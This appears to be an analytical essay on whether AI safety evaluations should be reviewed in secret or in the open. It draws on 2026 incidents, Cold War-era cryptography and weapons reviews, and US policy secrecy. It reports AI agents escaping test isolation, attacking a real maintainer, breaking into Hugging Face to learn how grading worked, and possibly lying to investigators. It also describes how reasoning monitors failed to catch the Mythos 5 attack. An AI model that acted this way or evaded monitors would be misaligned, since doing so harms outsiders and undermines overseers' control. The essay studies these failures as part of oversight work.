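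The institute also found fault with its own test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted limits. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, worked on its security with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how the institute designs tests.

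None of these failures came from letting in untrustworthy people, so clearances would not have prevented them. A classified network might have, because such networks normally have no connection to the public internet. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A model that escaped on a classified network could reach more sensitive systems.

### What the October investigation added

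On 23 October the institute published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers returned to the point just before the model submitted its malicious code. In long tasks, a model works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools.

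Mythos 5 attacked in every sample even after 16 such additions. Yet when asked directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task's limits. A section was then added telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

They also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the problem was specific to this test. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or fewer, and two never did. The low scores are hard to interpret because the newer Claude models often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's score is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

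The investigation is also an example of tiered access. A few researchers at the institute and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group got redacted versions. The institute was also sharing transcripts with METR for an independent review. The published excerpts hide the names of people and projects but still show how the model reasoned.

### If the tests had been secret

A fully closed venue would have learned some of this anyway. The institute's own staff raised the alarm and stopped the test. They could have improved their security without telling the public and shared the transcripts with Anthropic under a confidentiality agreement. They would probably have had to contact GitHub, the service that hosted the targeted project, and the people the model had approached, but could have told them very little.

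The lessons would have been harder to share with others. Evaluators commonly switched off classifiers and allowed internet access, so other organisations were taking similar risks. OpenAI's public disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. If OpenAI had reported its incident only to officials with clearances, Anthropic might have kept using a test environment that had been connected to the internet since at least January, and the companies its models had broken into might still not know.

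Publication also let readers compare two investigations of the same event. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as the institute's report. Järviniemi and colleagues noted that Anthropic's earlier work on its own incidents had likewise found Mythos 5's reasoning biased toward treating its targets as simulated. The agreement is reassuring, though the two groups had discussed their findings and so were not fully independent.

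Other evaluators can use one of the findings. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that the monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real. Any institute that relies on such a monitor, in a classified venue or an open one, needs to know about this weakness. The warning would not help anyone build a weapon, but it might help a person or a model fool a monitor.

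UK AISI, itself a fairly closed venue, chose to publish this failure and could do so without revealing how to carry out the attack. The American centre, which has halted its public reports, might not have published it.

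## Whether cleared reviewers can replace open peer review

Outside readers cannot check a biology rubric that is too dangerous to release. Supporters of closed evaluation would give such material to cleared reviewers, who are experts from outside the evaluating team with security clearances. Governments have relied on such reviewers for decades, with results ranging from very good to disastrous.

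### What reviewers do for an evaluation

A reviewer checks a test's validity, which is whether it measures what its makers say it measures. Suppose an institute gives a model 300 written questions and concludes that the model could help a novice in a laboratory. A reviewer might object that the questions only test textbook facts, which a novice could look up.

Other scientists can also repeat the measurement. If a model scores 61% on one institute's 300 questions, a second institute might write 300 of its own on the same subject and get 52%. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty. One set of questions is probably harder, or one team did more to draw out the model's ability, which neither institute could have learned from its own score.

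Reviewers also look for rival explanations. A new model that scores 20 points higher than its predecessor may know more biology, or the evaluators may have given it better tools, or the developer may have accidentally trained it on the test questions. Evaluators who expected a more dangerous model may not look beyond the explanation that it knows more biology.

Cleared reviewers can do the work of a scientific journal's reviewers, and may do it better, since journal reviewers rarely repeat an experiment. Journal review is also fairly closed, because an editor sends a confidential manuscript to only two or three people. But much of the scrutiny in open science comes after publication, from readers whom nobody chose, and a cleared panel can't replace them as easily.

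### Five experts and a secret cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a plan to give Americans strong encryption that the police could get past with a court order. A chip called Clipper would encrypt telephone calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher that the NSA had designed, and two agencies would hold the keys. Critics asked why anyone should trust a cipher they could not examine. The president had promised that respected outside experts would study the cipher and publicly report their findings.

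In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) described how the five of them reviewed the cipher. They met for three days in June, when the cipher's designer explained every feature and the head of the NSA's evaluation team presented its results. They then worked separately for about a month, met for three more days, and published on 28 July. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University used a Cray supercomputer at the NSA to test whether the cipher's output looked random, and the agency's staff helped to program and run her tests.

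The five reviewers were only partly independent. Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory. David Maher worked at AT&T on the telephone device that would contain the chip, and Stephen Kent already knew some of the NSA's classified ciphers. Such ties are hard to avoid because people who understand a secret field have usually worked in it.

The panel reviewing Skipjack admitted that it did not have time to evaluate the cipher on the NSA's scale. Dozens of people at the agency had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year. The panel therefore concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, and added several tests of its own.

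An attacker can always try every key, and the panel needed only arithmetic to estimate how long Skipjack would be safe from this. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, and those of DES, the existing standard, had 56. Each extra bit doubles the work, so Skipjack would take 2²⁴ times as long to break as DES. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.

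It was harder to judge whether a shortcut could break the cipher, but the panel saw no significant risk of one. It added that the cipher would be just as strong if everyone knew how it worked, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The panel said the design was kept secret to hide the NSA's techniques and to stop people from building compatible devices without the police access.

Outsiders could check this verdict five years later, when the government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) was circulated the next day, after several hours of work. Within about a week, the group had broken a variant that left out three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, which combine bits in a simple way. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998)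 describes this attack, which took about a million steps and 512 chosen messages. By 1999, members of the group had an attack on 31 of Skipjack's 32 rounds that was slightly faster than trying every key.

The attack did not extend to all 32 rounds, so the panel's verdict still held. But people who had read only the panel's report could not have known how small the margin was. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two of the cryptographers who discovered this, had also introduced the public to differential cryptanalysis, one of the attacks the panel checked for. They could hardly have served on the panel, because they worked in Israel and the US government had classified Skipjack as not releasable to foreign nationals.

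### A flaw in the system around the cipher

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, studied the part of the Clipper system that gave police access. Each encrypted conversation began with a 128-bit field containing a copy of the conversation's key, encrypted so that only the government could read it. Blaze wanted to know what stopped people from sending a fake field. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011), he recalled that the NSA gave him a prototype card with a similar chip and, to his surprise, agreed that he could publish what he found.

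The receiving chip did not have the sender's secret keys, so it could not check most of the field. It relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short value that it could calculate and compare. Sixteen bits have 65,536 possible values, so a random field would pass once in 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze could try random fields on his own card until one passed. A user who did this could still have a conversation protected by Skipjack, but the police would recover a useless key.

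Blaze needed no classified information for *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). He credited Ken Shirriff with apparently being the first to notice, in a public internet post that January, that the checksum might be vulnerable.

NIST played down the discovery. Its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* quoted Blaze's draft, in which he acknowledged that a 28-minute delay was too long for a telephone call, and pointed out that criminals had easier ways to avoid wiretaps. NIST also said that government researchers had "recognized and accepted" that a determined user could defeat the police access. Denning similarly told The New York Times (1994) that she did not think the flaw undermined Clipper, but that it was good to know what the vulnerabilities were.

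If NIST was right, insiders already knew about the weakness, and the public learned of it only because outsiders rediscovered it. A cleared reviewer may find a problem but not be allowed to mention it.

The closed and open reviews can't be fairly compared because they examined different things. The panel reported on the cipher and left the wider system for a later report, partly because some of it was still being designed. Blaze never examined the cipher. But a closed review of an AI evaluation could easily leave the same gap. A cleared virologist might approve every question in a test without seeing how the evaluators elicited the model's answers or isolated the computers. Several of the most serious failures of 2026 were in the isolation.

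### Rival weapons laboratories

The American nuclear weapons program provides the best case for closed review. Los Alamos National Laboratory designed the first atomic bombs, and in 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give it competition. Scientists at each have clearances, long experience with the same problems, and a professional interest in finding the other laboratory's mistakes.

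Their rivalry became more important after September 1992, when the United States last tested a nuclear weapon. Scientists must now use computer models, smaller experiments and inspections to judge whether an old warhead would still work. Los Alamos and Livermore assess each other's warheads as well as their own, and Congress requires the laboratories to have red teams challenge their yearly assessments. A National Academies committee judged in 2015 that this peer review was working well. The committee also wanted the laboratories to hold design competitions again, up to building a non-nuclear prototype, because staff were losing the chance to practise design.

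Outside scientists can also take part. In 2006 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances, reviewed the laboratories' research on how the plutonium cores of warheads age. Earlier estimates had put the cores' minimum life at 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that most types would last more than a century, and the government published an unclassified summary. The finding weakened the case for a large new factory to replace the cores, so these reviewers were willing to reach a conclusion that the factory's supporters didn't want.

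AI testing has little of this. The weapons laboratories have two large permanent staffs of similar skill, and they can compare their weapons models with data from more than 1,000 past explosions. AI evaluators have no comparable record of attacks to check a biology score against, and a newer AI model may be out before a second team finishes testing the old one. The British and American AI institutes, which jointly tested two models in late 2024, could become similar rivals. For now, the American centre is more like Sandia, which is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads and has no equal competitor to review them.

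Competition also fails to expose mistakes that benefit both competitors. Los Alamos and Livermore depend on the same agency for funding, and neither has much reason to argue that nuclear weapons need less research.

### Iraq's imaginary mobile laboratories

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told policymakers that Iraq had biological weapons and was producing germs in mobile laboratories. Investigators found neither after the invasion. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction.

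The story of the mobile laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. The Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. German intelligence would not let the Americans question him, and the one American official who met him before the war had doubts about him afterward. Some CIA officers suspected that he was making things up. Other analysts defended him, and Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his story at the United Nations. Curveball later admitted that he had invented it.

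Analysts had at least one good chance to notice that Curveball was wrong. Satellite images of a site he had described showed a wall blocking the route he said the trucks used. Rather than doubt him, analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive anyone watching by satellite.

In a separate dispute about nuclear weapons, in which everyone had a clearance, experts at the Energy Department correctly maintained that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were better suited to rockets than to uranium centrifuges, but most of the other agencies disagreed. Closed review can produce the correct answer and still have no effect if the people in charge can ignore it and nobody else knows about it.

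Kathleen Vogel, who studies biological weapons and intelligence, offered another explanation in her book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2012). She argued that American assessments focused on materials and equipment and neglected the practical skills and organisation that a weapons programme needs. Reviewers with the same background as the analysts would probably have neglected them too.

The commission recommended, among other things, an advisory group of biological scientists for the intelligence agencies. Its remedy for the failure of closed review was therefore partly to improve that review. The commission did not conclude that agencies should publish their evidence.

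An AI test score is easier to check than Curveball's story because a second team can rerun the test, but the threat model behind the test may not be. If an intelligence agency tells evaluators that a group is stuck on a particular step, a cleared virologist can say whether that step is difficult, but she probably cannot question the source.

### What outsiders found in AI tests

The more a developer publishes about an AI evaluation, the more flaws critics can find in it. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a critique from the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight developers. The most common tests were benchmarks that their creators had described publicly, which Ho and Berg could criticise in detail.

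One of them, ProtocolQA, inserts a mistake into a published laboratory procedure and asks the model to find it. Ho and Berg pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version, so it is unclear what a high score means. They had more confidence in the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems. Expert virologists with internet access average only 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

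Ho and Berg could say much less about private tests. For a trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had defined significant additional risk as a fivefold improvement over people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so the threshold was 125%, which is possible only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic had not published the range of scores. Ho and Berg accepted that developers have to hide some details of biological tests, but they doubted that information hazards explained omissions like this one, since knowing the range would not help someone build a weapon.

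A cleared reviewer could have quickly resolved the puzzle by asking Anthropic for the rubric, but someone first has to notice the puzzle, and Ho and Berg did so as outsiders comparing several companies. They also found that four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had apparently published nothing about biological testing. Despite their criticism, they thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because the available tests could not rule out serious risk.

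Outsiders have found more basic mistakes in the questions. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues rechecked part of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined, including wrong answers and questions too unclear to answer. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse checked chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder benchmark that specialists had written and reviewed. It found that published research contradicted the official answer to about 29% of the questions it checked.

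Cleared reviewers could catch many mistakes like these without reading a whole test. Suppose 30 of 300 secret questions have a wrong answer. A reviewer who checks 30 questions at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰), and will include three on average. That is enough to show the test needs correcting. But the reviewer must know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong answer, and very few people do on the hardest questions.

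### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a few outsiders without security clearances can learn from confidential material. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which they used to analyse the evidence.

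The agents were working on ExploitGym, a public capture-the-flag benchmark in which a model must attack a program through a particular flaw. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden flags before the break-in. They wrongly believed that a grader would also read their transcripts to check whether they had used the intended flaw, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked rather than to steal the answers. If so, better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive.

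The investigators also traced part of the problem to the benchmark. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be attacked through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board where they organised. A secret cyber test with similar mistakes could produce the same result, and fewer people would be able to point out the mistakes.

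METR has separately described what a proper investigation needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's access at OpenAI fell short in several ways.

| What METR says investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
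| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, with just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | How the behaviour arose in training was outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's plans for preventing another were out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. It limited the published report to 30 direct quotations of the models' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The published report opens with a statement that, except where the text says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

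The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They wrote that this had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings. A commenter on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes.

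The investigators' biggest practical problem was the volume of material, which a security clearance would not have fixed. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them.

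Repeated access helped. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but after the team raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited it back twice. The first two visits covered about 285 transcripts, and the team substantially revised its report when it received the rest. A panel that gave its verdict after one visit would have missed most of this.

### Who can get a clearance

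The METR investigation took 28 days from the agreement with OpenAI to publication, but getting a security clearance takes much longer. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) put the usual wait for Secret clearance at several months. Top Secret clearance with access to the most tightly controlled intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. A reviewer who has no clearance when the White House framework's 30-day window for a new model opens would therefore miss that window, and possibly the windows for the next few models.

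Clearances normally require American citizenship. Agencies can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to some classified information, but not to Top Secret material. The Institute for Law & AI warned that the citizenship requirement excludes a significant share of the AI experts working in the United States. It added that rules on past drug use may disqualify or deter others, especially in Silicon Valley, and that federal conflict-of-interest rules are another barrier.

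A rule that admits only citizens probably excludes a large part of the field, but the size of the excluded group is uncertain. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, examined researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, about 38% had taken their first degree in China and about 37% in the United States. A first degree is a poor guide to citizenship, however, because many immigrants become citizens and some Americans study abroad.

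Few reviewers may be eligible for a specialised test. Suppose 60 people in the country know enough about both virology and language models to review a secret biology evaluation. If half are citizens, 30 remain. If a third of those have a clearance or would apply for one, ten remain, and if half of those work for AI developers or own shares in them, that leaves five without those ties. Five people were enough to review Skipjack, but these five would also have to review every other model, and they may all have learned the subject in the same few laboratories.

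Governments can enlarge the pool of reviewers by clearing people in advance, as they do for JASON. They can also classify less. OpenAI relied on a contract and a right to redact, and Microsoft's biology data is open to vetted foreign scientists. Either arrangement could work for a test that contains hazardous biology but no intelligence secrets.

### A proposal for independent assessors

In October 2026 Mingyan (Iris) Liu, a fellow at the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a way to add cleared outsiders to the American system. The federation's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June executive order the director of the NSA both helps set the classified benchmarks and decides which models meet them, with nobody outside to catch errors.

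Liu proposes using federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term agreements, and they already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Her four candidates are centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money.

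The proposed procedure has five steps:

1. The agencies named in the executive order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to one of the centres.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report that says whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short, or leaves the matter undetermined, along with the method and its limitations.
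5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision.

The full text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, suggests a budget of $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. It estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years, made up of 20 to 30 for the tests themselves, 12 to 18 for secure computing and 6 to 10 for reports. Liu describes the staffing figures as very general and hypothetical. After the first year, the budget implies a cost of $0.7–3.3 million per evaluation. The work would use less than 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department's centres each year.

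Liu considered giving the job to the NIST testing centre but thought its budget was too small to test so many models within 30 days. She acknowledged that government auditors have criticised the research centres for weak oversight, noncompetitive contracts and a tendency to expand beyond their original purpose. But she thought these problems do not much reduce the quality of their technical work, and that the centres would still be better than having the NSA check itself.

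The centres would be more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pay for the assessments. One of the candidates, the Institute for Defense Analyses, hosted the Skipjack panel's first meeting and has long done cryptographic research for the NSA. Its staff could probably tell the agency that a model had failed a test, but they would find it harder to say that the test was bad, and the proposal does not clearly ask them to. The centres would apply other people's benchmarks, which repeats the measurement without checking its validity.

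Their reports would also be classified, whereas the president had promised the Skipjack panel that it could publish its conclusions. The Defense Department could require each centre to publish a short unclassified statement on whether it considered the benchmark sound and whether it disagreed with the final decision.

It could also copy the rivalry between Los Alamos and Livermore by having two centres test each model separately. On Liu's figures, the second set of tests would add 20 to 30 staff-years, for a total of 58 to 88. That is still less than 1.5% of the department's annual limit, but finding the extra cleared staff who understand AI might be harder than paying for them.

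## Whether secrecy stays limited to hazardous material: the United States in 2026

The independent assessors Liu proposes would see only the models and tests that officials sent them. They could not stop officials from extending secrecy to matters unrelated to weapons, as many critics of closed evaluation fear will happen. The United States in 2026 is a useful case because a presidential order in June classified one part of the government's AI testing, so anyone can compare that part with what officials later withheld. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources or from an organisation suing the government.

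### What the testing centre kept back in May

NIST's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced on 5 May, cover tests before and after a model's release, and joint research. NIST's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST did not say how many had led to a public report.

The centre kept its test contents and many of its results secret. An information hazard could explain some of this, because attackers who learned that a model with weakened safeguards had helped with a weapon would know that the safeguards were worth breaking. Commercial confidentiality could also explain some of it, since several of the models were unreleased and their developers would not have wanted competitors to read about them. But the centre published some findings, such as those on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so it did not treat every result as too dangerous to release.

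### What the June order classified

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to develop the process for measuring cyber capabilities and to design the voluntary framework for early government access. Under the framework, developers would help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a covered model before its general release. The order describes the measurement process, but not the framework, as classified.

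The classified process applies only to "advanced cyber capabilities". The order does not mention tests for biological weapons or for models that act autonomously, so it does not require those tests to be either classified or public.

Information hazards are a good explanation for classifying the contents of a cyber benchmark, which may include working attacks on real software. They are a weaker explanation for classifying the threshold, unless officials defined it by naming particular kinds of attack, which would show foreign governments which attacks the NSA feared.

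The order also changed who was in charge, giving both tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks. These agencies must consult the Commerce Department through NIST, whose centre had been doing most of the government's unclassified testing.

### The pause in public reports

About a week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The officials behind the instruction reportedly included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The centre was expected to keep testing models and sharing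 its findings within the government.

The pause stopped publication of the centre's evaluation results. It reportedly came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A report that a model had such capabilities could be an idea hazard, but that does not justify pausing every report. A finding that a model performed badly, or that a Chinese model was behind its American rivals, would not help an attacker, and officials could have reviewed each report before release. The pause also went further than the order, which classified a process for cyber tests and gave no instruction about the centre's publications.

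Gizmodo's account suggests another explanation. The Journal described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and some officials reportedly thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Officials may have wanted to avoid two parts of the government publishing different verdicts on the same model during the changeover. Such an ordinary administrative reason would justify only a short pause.

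A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, but this did not explain the instruction. The centre was still not publishing in November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it was not publishing. The AP report supports the claim that publication stopped, but the evidence for the reason still comes from the Journal's sources.

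### Access decisions before the framework was finished

On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the directive that led to the worldwide suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Protect Democracy alleges in its complaint that Mythos 5 at first returned only to organisations that government agencies had designated as trusted partners, and that nobody has published the organisations' names or the criteria for choosing them. The department lifted its controls on both models on 30 June.

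The complaint also alleges, "on information and belief", that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its most advanced models to partners the government had vetted. The legal phrase means that the plaintiff believes the claim but may not yet be able to prove it. Forlini separately reported that officials had worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July.

These decisions set rules for who could use a model and on what conditions. An information hazard might justify concealing the technical finding that led officials to act against Anthropic's models, especially if the finding described a way around the models' safeguards. It would not justify concealing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, unless those criteria also described that weakness.

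In mid-July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse where companies and the government share newly discovered software flaws and coordinate patches. An unpatched flaw is a clear information hazard, so keeping the clearinghouse's contents secret makes sense. Protect Democracy alleges that the White House also failed to disclose the participating companies, their terms of participation, and the programme's legal basis. The companies' names might show an attacker where to look for unpatched flaws, but the terms and legal basis would be of little use to one.

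### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over the framework with invited companies. Three unnamed sources in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* said that only participating companies would get the details.

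Even those companies, which had sent back changes to the draft, did not get a copy to keep. Officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the document. The companies were therefore largely relying on memory, sources later told Axios, and may break a rule by accident because they cannot reread it.

The official who announced the framework also told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In its complaint, Protect Democracy treats this remark as an acknowledgement that the framework was unclassified. That is a natural reading, but it goes slightly further than the official's words, which were about unclassified things in general.

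The White House did not answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private, though Mitchell reported that the secrecy had been defended on national-security grounds and because the document was unfinished. Semafor's sources said officials had told the companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework. Plans for a promotional event suggest that officials did not consider the framework's existence or purpose dangerous to discuss, though the administration may have intended to describe it only in general terms.

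The details leaked to Axios contained little that an attacker could use. According to multiple sources, the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national-security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials from several offices, rather than a single agency, conduct the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

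During the review, developers would reportedly have to store the model in a high-security environment, keep detailed records of who used it and limit employees' access. An information hazard could best explain secrecy about this part of the framework, since an exact description of the storage arrangements might help someone steal the model. But officials could have blacked out such details.

Nolan (2026) noted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the limits on access might stop a developer from using its own model during the review. Governance proposals had often overlooked such internal use, even though an unreleased model had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If Nolan's reading is right, the secret framework contained a safety measure that outside researchers would have wanted to study and perhaps copy.

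Axios learned in September that the framework also had no process for companies to publicly report harm caused by models they had not yet released. Outsiders might have noticed this gap in August if they had been able to read the framework. A White House official replied only that the administration was still working with industry to put the framework into practice. The gap could have practical consequences, since it was OpenAI's public account of the Hugging Face attack that prompted Anthropic to search for similar incidents. As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework, according to CBS News.

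### The lawsuit and the 132 redacted pages

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. It sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction to speed up the response, arguing that new models were going through the process every few weeks and the information would soon be out of date.

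In mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. According to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026), the pages revealed little except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the plaintiff's lead counsel, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse", but she did not allege a specific corrupt decision in that statement.

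The parties then narrowed the request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE and the legal authority for both programmes. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director replied for itself and three other agencies. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them. Bot Mutiny described the accompanying index, which lists each record and the grounds for withholding it.

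| Withheld record | Pages | Government's grounds | How disclosure might help an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and privilege | Precise security arrangements could help a thief |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Privilege | No obvious way |
| 28 messages identifying trusted partners to AI developers, dated 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality | The names could show a thief who has an unreleased model |

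The index does not describe any of these records as a test question, an answer or a result. Protect Democracy had asked only about the rules. The dates show that officials were approving trusted partners more than a month before they finished the framework.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused despite a September agreement between the two sides. Bot Mutiny's account of the September filing mentions only the narrower request, and narrowing a request would not by itself oblige the government to release anything.

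### The government's grounds for withholding the records

The government applied the exemption for classified information to the framework and the 28 messages, which make up 53 of the 60 pages. It argued that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The exemption covers only properly classified records, so the government's use of it is hard to reconcile with the August remark if that remark was about the framework.

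They can be reconciled if, for example, the official was speaking generally or someone classified the framework afterwards. President Obama's 2009 order on classification allows agencies to classify a record after receiving a request for it, as long as a senior official takes part and considers each document separately. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, officials should normally have shown it only to company staff with security clearances.

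The strongest reason for withholding the messages is that the names in them came from confidential customer lists, which AI developers had given the government for national-security purposes. Customer lists are a common kind of trade secret, because a competitor could use them to approach a developer's best clients. Companies might also stop supplying the lists if the government published them. Publishing the names could also create a security risk, since a hacker seeking an unreleased model might find it easier to break into a small trusted partner than into OpenAI.

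But these reasons for withholding the names would not prevent officials from publishing how many partners they had approved, what kinds of organisation these were or what criteria they had met. A hospital that wants early access to a model to protect its network needs to know the criteria but not who else applied.

The government also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law encourages companies to tell the government about cyber threats and defences, partly by exempting what they share from disclosure. The exemption might protect some technical information in the messages. It applies less clearly to a framework that officials wrote themselves, unless the framework repeats information that companies supplied.

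The last ground was privilege, which the government applied to the framework and the draft order. It cited three kinds:

- Deliberative-process privilege protects discussions before a decision, so that officials can give frank advice without worrying that the public will later read it.
- Presidential-communications privilege protects communications involved in advising the president.
- Attorney-client privilege protects legal advice.

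These are good reasons to withhold the draft order, which included officials' discussions with government lawyers about legal authority. If the public could read every abandoned draft, officials might put less in writing. Deliberative-process privilege is a weaker ground for withholding the framework, because it normally doesn't cover final documents and the White House had announced that the framework was complete. The presidential privilege can cover final documents, but the government had already shown this one to several companies. None of these privileges depends on whether the information is hazardous.

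The government also said that it could not reasonably separate any part of the records for release. Withholding whole documents can keep a lot of harmless material secret. Suppose a document has 70 paragraphs, and each independently has a 2% chance of containing something hazardous. If officials withhold only the hazardous paragraphs, readers will see about 98% of the text, but if they withhold any document with at least one such paragraph, there is a 76% chance that readers will see nothing (1 − 0.98⁷⁰).

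A judge can ask to read withheld records in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. This would subject the secrecy to outside review, although American courts usually give officials considerable deference on national-security claims. By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on the government's grounds for withholding records in the documents it reviewed.

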